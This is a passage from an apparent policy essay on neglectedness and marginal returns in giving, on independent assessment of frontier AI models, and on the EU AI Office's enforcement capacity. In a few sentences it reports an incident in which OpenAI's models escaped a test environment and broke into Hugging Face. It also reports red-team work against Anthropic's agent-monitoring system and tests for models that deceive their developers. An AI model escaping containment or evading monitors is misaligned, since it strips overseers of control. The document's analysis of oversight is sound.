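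Politics has similar thresholds, because a law either passes or fails. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* describes two donors who can each fund either a project with quick results or an institutional change. The quick project does 0.6 units of good with one donor and 1 unit with two. The institutional change does 2 units, but only if both donors fund it. Donors who always take the easiest gains first will both choose the quick project and achieve half of what they could have. To get the larger benefit, they would have to coordinate, or one would have to save up.

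Broi also explains why thresholds matter less than this example suggests. The two donors know exactly how much the change costs, but real campaigners usually don't. Suppose campaigners know only that a law will pass once total spending reaches some amount between $1 million and $100 million, and that each doubling in that range is equally likely to be enough. Cotton-Barratt's formulas for a single problem of unknown difficulty then give the next $1 million a 15% chance of success if the law hasn't passed after $1 million of spending, and a 4% chance if it hasn't passed after $10 million. The expected return on each extra $1 million therefore falls as spending grows, even though the benefit will arrive all at once.

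At $90 million the chance is back up to about 10%, because little of the range is left. An expensive campaign that is nearly over can therefore be a better investment than a moderately crowded one, provided the upper limit of $100 million is reliable.

A known upfront cost also changes the expected return. If researchers need a $10 million laboratory before they can start on a question of unknown difficulty, nobody should expect an answer for $2 million. Cotton-Barratt lists this among the cases where expected returns are not logarithmic. A donor should therefore worry about thresholds most when the minimum cost is known and is more than they can afford, as it might be for a factory or a testing laboratory.

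Returns can also rise because a field has plenty of one resource and too little of another. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours' team suggests measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. On that measure, if funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, the effect of adding one more worker doubles. Someone could therefore achieve a lot by working for a regulator that has a generous budget and many empty posts, even if giving it more money would achieve little.

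### What other funders know

The 95-fold advantage assumed that the two fields were equally productive, but this is often untrue, since large fields tend to have more useful work to do. *Against neglectedness* points out that a bigger problem usually has more parts, so there are more easy ones to do first. Building a robust system of global governance involves vastly more separate tasks than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, so returns should diminish much more slowly.

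Funders may also have put their money into the large field because they know it is productive. To include this in the logarithmic formula, suppose a donor estimates a field's productivity at P but has missed something worth u, so that the true marginal return is (P + u)/R. If other funders chose fields at random, u would average zero whatever the size of the field, and the donor could safely use P/R. But if they know something about u, they will have given more to fields where u is higher, so a small budget is evidence that the donor's estimate is too high.

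Suppose two fields look equally promising to a donor, but one has $10 million and the other has $1 billion. If the other funders know nothing that the donor doesn't, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good in the small field. At the opposite extreme, all funders share the donor's values, know how productive every field really is, and move their money whenever they see a better use for it. They stop only when the last dollar does equal good in both fields, so the large field must be 100 times as productive as the donor thought, and neglect gives the donor no advantage. If the truth is in between and the large field is ten times as productive as it looks, an extra dollar still does ten times as much good in the small field.

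In the extreme case, fields with no funding offer the lowest return. Informed funders have deliberately left them empty because even the first dollar there would do less good than another dollar elsewhere.

Controlling for scale and solvability doesn't remove the problem, because the donor can control only for P. Assuming from the start that neglected problems are somewhat less solvable than crowded ones would help. A donor who gives every problem nearly the same solvability score is in effect assuming that other funders choose without regard to solvability.

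Cotton-Barratt argues in a comment on *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* that if altruistic funding worked like an efficient market, funders would already have taken the best opportunities, and the best remaining ones would be about equally good.

Altruistic funding is much less efficient than the stock market. Many analysts have usually looked at a cheap share, while a project with no donors may never have had a serious review. *Against neglectedness* went through a Wikipedia list of 76 animal charities based in the United Kingdom and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. Most of the essay's intended readers would consider factory farming the most important problem on the list. If they are right, most of the money is given for reasons other than impact.

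### Reasons for neglect

The informed-funder objection is much weaker when a field is neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good the work does. In the model above, suppose other funders give less to a field because they care less than the donor about the people it helps. Their lower funding is then no evidence about u, and the small field keeps its full advantage. The donor should therefore look for neglect that other people's values or incentives would explain, and give less weight to neglect with no obvious cause.

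By this standard, the neglect of respirator stockpiles is little reason to doubt their value, since they would lack an obvious buyer even if they were an excellent idea. Regulators' shortage of specialists is partly explained in the same way, because private firms outbid them whether or not regulatory work is valuable. But some specialists may also stay away because they expect a regulator without adequate legal powers to achieve little, which would be a reason for a newcomer to hesitate too.

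Neglect is a weaker sign of a high return when success would be rewarded. A company that invented a cheaper mask for everyday use in hospitals could sell it, and an economist who found a reliable way to prevent conflict would become famous. If few people are making progress on such problems, the most likely explanation is that the problems are hard.

The reason a problem is neglected also affects how long the neglect will last. People who overlook a danger because it seems remote may start paying for protection as soon as it becomes obvious, whereas people who don't care about those at risk may never do so. When the danger is overlooked because it seems remote, an early donor may achieve more by drawing attention to the problem than by working on it directly.

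Defenders of the criterion often say that neglectedness is only a first filter for deciding which problems to look into. *Against neglectedness* accepts that this describes some of the best research in effective altruism, such as GiveWell's recommendations on tropical diseases, which have independent evidence behind them. It objects that 80,000 Hours gave neglectedness the same weight as the other two factors, and cited US government spending on climate change, roughly $8 billion a year, as an argument against working on it. The essay argues that even a brief investigation provides better evidence than the size of a budget.

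The filter also works only as well as neglect predicts marginal return, even when it is used only as a first stage. Neglect is still a reasonable guide to what to read about first, because a researcher who looks into a neglected problem and finds nothing has lost only a few days. But it is a poor reason to rule anything out, since a researcher who rejects a crowded field because of its budget may never find out about any neglected work inside it.

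Investigating neglected problems is also useful because people usually learn more from the first study of a subject than from the hundredth. However, funders who test many new ideas and back the ones that do best in a single early study will end up backing several flukes. Information can also be worth more in a crowded field, where funders can use it to redirect more money.

### Leverage instead of neglectedness

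If returns are constant, the usual formula gives the right total, but its parts become confusing. Suppose each worker solves 0.1% of a problem per year, however many others there are. Doubling a workforce of ten would solve another 1% a year, and doubling a workforce of 100 would solve another 10%. The problem seems to become more solvable as it gets more crowded, but only because doubling a larger workforce adds more people.

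MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer an alternative that works for any curve. They start with the average progress per unit of work, which is the whole problem divided by the total work needed to solve it. They then multiply this by what they call leverage:

progress from one more unit of work = average progress per unit × leverage

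Leverage is the amount the next unit of work achieves divided by the amount the average unit achieves. If a problem takes 1,000 worker-years to solve, the average worker-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next worker-year would solve 0.5%, leverage is 5.

With constant returns, leverage is always 1, so the number of people already at work makes no difference. With logarithmic returns, leverage starts high and falls as work accumulates. In a problem that takes 1,000 worker-years, with returns that are logarithmic after the first year of work, leverage is about 14 after ten worker-years and 1.4 after 100. It falls below 1 after about 145 worker-years, when most of the work remains.

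Returns can also increase as a field grows. Suppose the first 100 worker-years are all preparation and the remaining 900 each solve an equal share of the problem. Leverage is zero during the preparation and 1.1 afterwards, so it is lowest when the field is most neglected. A funder who can pay for the preparation and some of the later work should average leverage over all the work the grant would fund, because the leverage of the next worker-year alone would make the project look worthless.

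Leverage is hard to estimate because it depends on the total work a problem needs, which nobody knows for a research question of unknown difficulty. The amount of work already done is at least partly on record, which may be why people continue to use neglectedness. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, suggests that most people measure the resources already spent because that is easier than measuring how much easy work is left. He argues that converting one into the other is hard because the curves for different problems have different scales and shapes.

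Leverage is more practical for repeated tasks. If each respirator costs about the same and protects one worker, leverage stays close to 1 whether a country has stockpiled none or ten million. The case for buying more then depends on the price of a respirator and the value of protecting the next worker, and a small existing stockpile adds little to that case.

### Three questions about a neglected opportunity

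A donor or job-seeker who has found a neglected piece of work can check it with three questions.

1. **Why is this neglected?** A good answer names something that would keep people away even if the work were valuable, such as low pay, the lack of a paying customer, or benefits that go to strangers. If the only answer is that nobody has thought of it, the next question becomes more important.

2. **Who would know if it were a bad idea?** Usually somebody has tried the work, funded it or turned it down. With respirators, one group to ask is the state officials who have been discarding their 2020 masks. Reusable masks would expire more slowly, but somebody would still have to pay for the warehouse. If informed people considered the work and rejected it for reasons that still apply, the estimate of its value should come down. If nobody has looked, the small budget is no evidence against it.

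3. **Is there a minimum useful size?** A power station that needs 60 people to run may gain little from masks for 20 of them. Someone with less than the minimum should find out whether others will provide the rest, and if they won't, choose work that is already under way.

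## AI assurance: who checks AI systems, who pays and how many do it

AI assurance consists of two markets of very different sizes. In Britain alone, hundreds of firms offer to check the AI that ordinary businesses use. Far fewer organisations examine frontier models using confidential information from the companies that build them, and the argument that assurance is neglected is mostly about this small group. These assessors rely on the companies they assess to give them access and sometimes to pay them, so independent checks could stay scarce even if everyone agreed they were valuable.

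### One assessment from start to finish

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own systems. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research unaided could greatly speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how METR checked Anthropic's argument.

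METR's review was narrow in scope and didn't cover the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but lacked the expertise to investigate it properly.

Access began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could discuss these with Anthropic employees in a shared Slack channel.

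Opus 4.6 already scored too highly on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees' opinions. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. For its review, METR examined the survey and compared Anthropic's conclusion with METR's earlier measurements of Claude models, but ran no new experiments.

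METR found several weaknesses. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them individually. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed them hard. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example if models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

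METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that the risk was low, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

METR sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information and, because the arrangement was a pilot, block publication, but it did neither.

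Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to correct the statement and published an updated review without that criticism. METR also recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%, but it had no power to require any of these changes.

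The process took nine weeks and came after the model's release, too late to delay the model, though it could improve Anthropic's next report. Other assessments test a company's defences directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

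These exercises are some of the best evidence that an extra assessor can still achieve a lot. In a few weeks, one or two people found weaknesses at companies that employ thousands. If the easy discoveries had run out, such a small effort would probably have found less.

### The broad market in Britain

The UK government's estimate of 524 assurance companies comes from a market study, *Assuring a responsible future for AI* (2024), which classed only 84 of them as specialists. The rest sell assurance alongside other products. Together the 524 employed about 12,572 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of 24 people and a little under £2 million per company. The government's September 2025 roadmap also refers to 161 assurance firms based in the UK, so the larger figure counts all companies active in the market, including those based elsewhere.

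The roadmap says that little is known about the quality of these services. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues one. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

To raise quality, the government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individuals, because the technical standards for judging methods and firms are still developing. Certifying methods could also be slow. In cybersecurity, a comparable process took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the cost.

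The roadmap's most quoted projection is that the market could add over £18.8 billion of value by 2035. It assumes that the country removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it is largely a forecast about adoption. To reach that figure, the market would have to grow more than eighteenfold in eleven years, or about 30% a year. In November 2024 the government had announced a figure of about £6.5 billion for 2035, which requires growth of about 18% a year. The two official figures are so far apart that neither is a firm basis for choosing a career or making a grant.

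A market forecast also estimates what customers may pay, which can differ greatly from the harm that assessors prevent. A bank might buy a bias audit to satisfy its lawyers, while nobody pays for a check that would mostly protect third parties. Where customers will pay, new firms can enter without help from donors. The broad market is young and uneven in quality, but its size gives philanthropists little reason to expect an unusually high return from funding another general provider.

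### The few who assess frontier models

Frontier AI assessment is tiny by comparison. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or secretly work against their developers, had 15 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also writes that few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely.

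METR's funding changed much faster than its staff numbers. On 14 August 2026 it announced raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. In October, CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million of contributions on METR's 2024 tax filing, and reported that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Commitments are promises that may cover several years, so METR's income hasn't necessarily grown fivefold. Even so, the change is large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the following year.

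A large early grant had come through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund big proposals. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. The $71 million is more than four times that amount.

Other assessors have grown in different ways:

- **Vals AI** is a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.
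- **Apollo Research** has changed from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can also take investment. It sells a tool called Watcher that monitors AI coding agents, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it announced a Washington office and further hiring.
- **AVERI**, the institute where Brundage works, develops standards for audits and argues for their adoption. Fortune reported in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million.

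Vals AI's growth is weaker evidence about safety than the other figures. A company choosing software will pay to find out whether a model can handle its tax documents, but it has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model would deceive its developer.

Money is probably no longer the main constraint, at least for METR. A donation that would clearly have made a difference in November 2025 now helps only if it funds something METR couldn't do with the $71 million it already has. An experienced engineer may be more useful, since METR has far more money per employee than it did a year earlier. But neither money nor staff helps much if AI companies don't give assessors the access they need.

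### The demand that arrived in autumn 2026

Until recently, developers could choose whether to invite an outside assessor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found that company safety plans sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Political pressure grew after a series of accidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

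On 29 September 2026 the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would fund the assessors, what they would see or who they would report to.

The promise gained a deadline on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates would not be breaking the law.

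Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen assessors. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that it was working with METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced a month later with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary widely:

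| Company | Assessor | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six staff with access similar to an employee's; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological section of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, simulated attacks and checks on behaviour | Anthropic pays |
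| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Unintended behaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

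The table also shows that demand could quickly exceed supply. If each of the six companies wanted a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people. METR couldn't provide them without giving up most of its other work. Apollo's team at OpenAI is about a third the size of Apollo's January workforce.

Legislators have begun to write rules for independent verification organisations, private assessors that a government licenses or registers to check AI companies against set criteria. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed a market of this kind in June 2025. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills based on the idea, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such a system.

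At the federal level the idea is still a proposal. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with verification organisations as a key provision. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Europe has gone further on external evaluation through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who sign it must undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model goes on sale. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The requirement also depends on whether a developer can find a qualified assessor, so each new assessor, besides carrying out evaluations,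 makes it harder for developers to use a shortage as an excuse.

A second gap in the code is that it calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't specify what this means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A company could therefore meet the demand for an outside assessor while showing that assessor very little.

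### What assessors can see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its written reasoning. With white-box access, the assessor can examine the model's internal calculations and the numbers that define it. They put access to documents, training data, source code and company records in a separate category called outside-the-box access.

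The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. If a model deceives its user in a black-box test, the assessor knows it sometimes deceives people. If the model behaves well, it may be safe, or the assessor may have asked the wrong questions. Training data and internal records can help the assessor tell which, but in early 2026 outside assessors rarely or never got them.

Outside assessments of frontier models are also short, seldom lasting more than a few weeks and sometimes only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and another researcher to investigate. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly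 worse than human researchers'.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on access and effort. The first is roughly the best that assessors did at the start of 2026. At the second, an assessor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an assessor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so developing them is one area where research money could still be useful.

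Anthropic's agreement with METR improves on the arrangements of the spring. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them.

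OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, and critics say the November agreements fall short. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements are for short pilots without access to the company's internal messages. None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI decides which of its staff Apollo may speak to, and that, according to a footnote to the announcement, METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

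Apollo's publication terms show how control of access can limit a report even without a veto. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. But if an employee tells it something important, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If neither happens, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the employee said.

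Employees may also hesitate to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they say.

### Who pays, and why leniency can be profitable

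Control of access is more worrying because many assessors need the work and can't afford to walk away from a bad agreement. Suppose a company pays an assessor $2 million a year, and the assessor expects the contract to continue for another four years. If a critical report makes the company 25 percentage points more likely to end the contract now, writing one costs the assessor $2 million in expected revenue. This can matter even without corruption, because an analyst who knows what the client hopes to hear may give it the benefit of the doubt too often.

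Competition can make the problem worse. Outsiders usually can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, because both end in a similar certificate. If buyers mainly want the certificate, the quicker and more lenient firm will win the contract. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could turn into "rubber stamping", and compare it with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture raises this concern. Anthropic is paying for the work, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. The two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that resident assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture offended Anthropic, it could lose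 other business as well as the assessment contract. This gives outsiders more reason to doubt a favourable result, though it doesn't show that Accenture's work will be lenient.

METR avoids most of this conflict by relying on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

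But assessors funded by donors still need a developer's permission to examine its models. METR took no payment for its review in the spring, and Anthropic could still have blocked publication. An assessor that offends a developer may lose the chance to examine its next model, even if the developer doesn't pay it. This is a strong reason to expect independent assessment to remain scarce.

### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules for auditors

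An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. Large polluting factories there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator.

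They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
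4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were falsified.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate readings.

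The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are assigned and paid. Its numbers are much harder to apply to frontier AI, because pollution has a legal limit and a physical measurement that another engineer can repeat, whereas AI has few agreed limits and two competent assessors may design different tests and reach different conclusions. A central body could still punish obvious carelessness, but it would have difficulty paying assessors for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

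Random assignment also works best with many similar auditors. A biosecurity specialist can't replace someone who studies deception, and a few organisations can't rotate freely among a few developers. Gujarat's factories had to admit the auditors, and the regulator could punish factories that polluted too much, whereas an AI company under a voluntary accord in the United States can refuse a particular assessor or end the arrangement.

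The researchers tested all the changes together, so they couldn't say how much each one achieved alone. For AI, repeated checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second assessor could rerun a sample of tests and reread some of the records behind a report. The first assessor would know that somebody might find careless work, even if the same company paid for both assessments.

### Other ways to pay

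Checks can start sooner when the AI company pays for them. Anthropic could hire Accenture in September without waiting for a law or a donor, and a developer with billions of dollars can easily afford a large team. Company payment may be the only way to meet a deadline of 31 December. But it is also the arrangement most like the one that failed in Gujarat, so it needs other protections, such as long contracts that a company can't cancel after a bad report and a guaranteed right to publish.

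A pooled fund would keep developers from choosing the assessors they pay for. Each developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would decide whom to hire. Even a levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of spending by AI companies would raise $50 million a year, nearly four times the contributions METR received in 2024. The weak point is the body that runs the fund, because if developers appoint its board, they may favour agreeable assessors as a group even though no single developer can reward an assessor directly. Anthropic says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources, but no such levy exists yet.

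Insurers could also pay for assessments. They lose money if an assessor understates the risk of AI accidents they cover, so they want an accurate answer. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising, though some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any single payment model, because there has been little research on how well the alternatives work.

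Government funding removes the commercial conflict of interest, and a government can also give those it funds a legal right of entry. It can pay for work that has no customer, as the UK government does through its £11 million fund for new assurance methods. But that fund is small next to METR's $71 million, and public budgets change when governments do. A ministry that wants its country's AI industry to grow may also prefer reassuring results.

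A licence shows customers that an assessor meets a minimum standard, whoever pays for the assessment. The risk of losing it also gives the assessor a reason to resist pressure from clients. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on large AI companies and start approving everything. But Gujarat had already certified its auditors before the experiment, and they still misreported on a large scale. California could therefore register many qualified assessors without making any of them independent.

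Licensing is more effective if somebody checks the licensed firms. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The proposed body would set standards and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists to fund independent checks on audit quality. These checks may be a better use of a modest grant than another general-purpose assessor. A few skilled people could compare published assessments, look for unsupported claims and repeat the tests that need only public access to a model, all without any company's permission. Repeating the confidential parts would require access that only a developer or a government can grant, though a donor can request it.

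## Regulatory capacity: the staff, skills and powers of AI regulators

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, but only about 40 people work in the unit that oversees the most advanced ones. Britain, by contrast, has a large, well-funded institute that tests frontier models but has no power to issue orders.

### One case from complaint to remedy

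Suppose a small company builds a tool on a large developer's general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals to summarise patient records. After an update, the tool starts contacting outside websites. The developer won't explain what it changed, and the company suspects the developer skipped the risk assessment that the AI Act requires for the most advanced models.

The company can complain to the AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it has to show that it builds on the model, make a reasoned case, attach any evidence it has and email a signed form. It can't do this anonymously, so a company that depends on the developer may hesitate to complain. The developer's engineers have a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

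When a customer complains that an AI system is behaving strangely, someone at the AI Office has to work out whether the behaviour is a breach of the law, an ordinary fault or the customer's own mistake. This takes technical skill as well as legal training, and complaints pile up if too few people can do it.

The next step is a formal request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. A developer that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the threat of a fine doesn't help an official who asks for the wrong information. An official who has never tested models may accept a summary instead of asking for the raw results of particular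 tests, as an experienced tester would.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts from the 60-member Scientific Panel. The office also needs computers and a secure place to run the tests. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own test environments, so it had the right to examine models before it had all the equipment (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

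If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the AI Office can first discuss remedies with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, the office can order the developer to fix the problem or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. An official who can't tell whether a proposed fix would work negotiates from a weak position. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

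How much one more person adds to a regulator depends heavily on which post they fill, because a shortage at any stage can hold up the whole case. Suppose an agency has 12 engineers and enough lawyers for 20 cases a year. Each case takes three engineers four months, so the engineers can finish 12 a year. Hiring more lawyers would leave the total at 12, while hiring three more engineers would raise it to 15. If the agency has only enough secure computing to evaluate eight cases a year, neither kind of hire would help.

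### What the AI Office has done so far

According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Two days later, Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one.

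Some of the requests went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. These cases need few specialists, since anyone can check whether a summary exists. Other requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. For these, officials have to judge whether a technical answer is convincing.

Three months later, the Commission was still asking questions in the second kind of case. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter the same month, several non-profits and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines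 and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

A slow start isn't strong evidence of weak enforcement. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph says platforms still began to take the law more seriously. However, the team behind those cases was larger than the one enforcing the AI Act and had years of experience with competition law.

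Extra engineers could help regulators establish what happened in an incident, but only legislators or judges can settle whether the law covers it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while being tested before release, and the AI Act generally exempts such testing. The New York Times therefore considered the break-in a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Regulators can sometimes use another law instead. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026).

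### How many people enforce the Act

The AI Office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower count for the unit.

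The larger figure overstates how many staff enforce the Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. Four promote or coordinate AI in fields such as robotics and health, and the other two enforce the Act, covering safety and legal compliance. Together, those two employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, or about half of the office.

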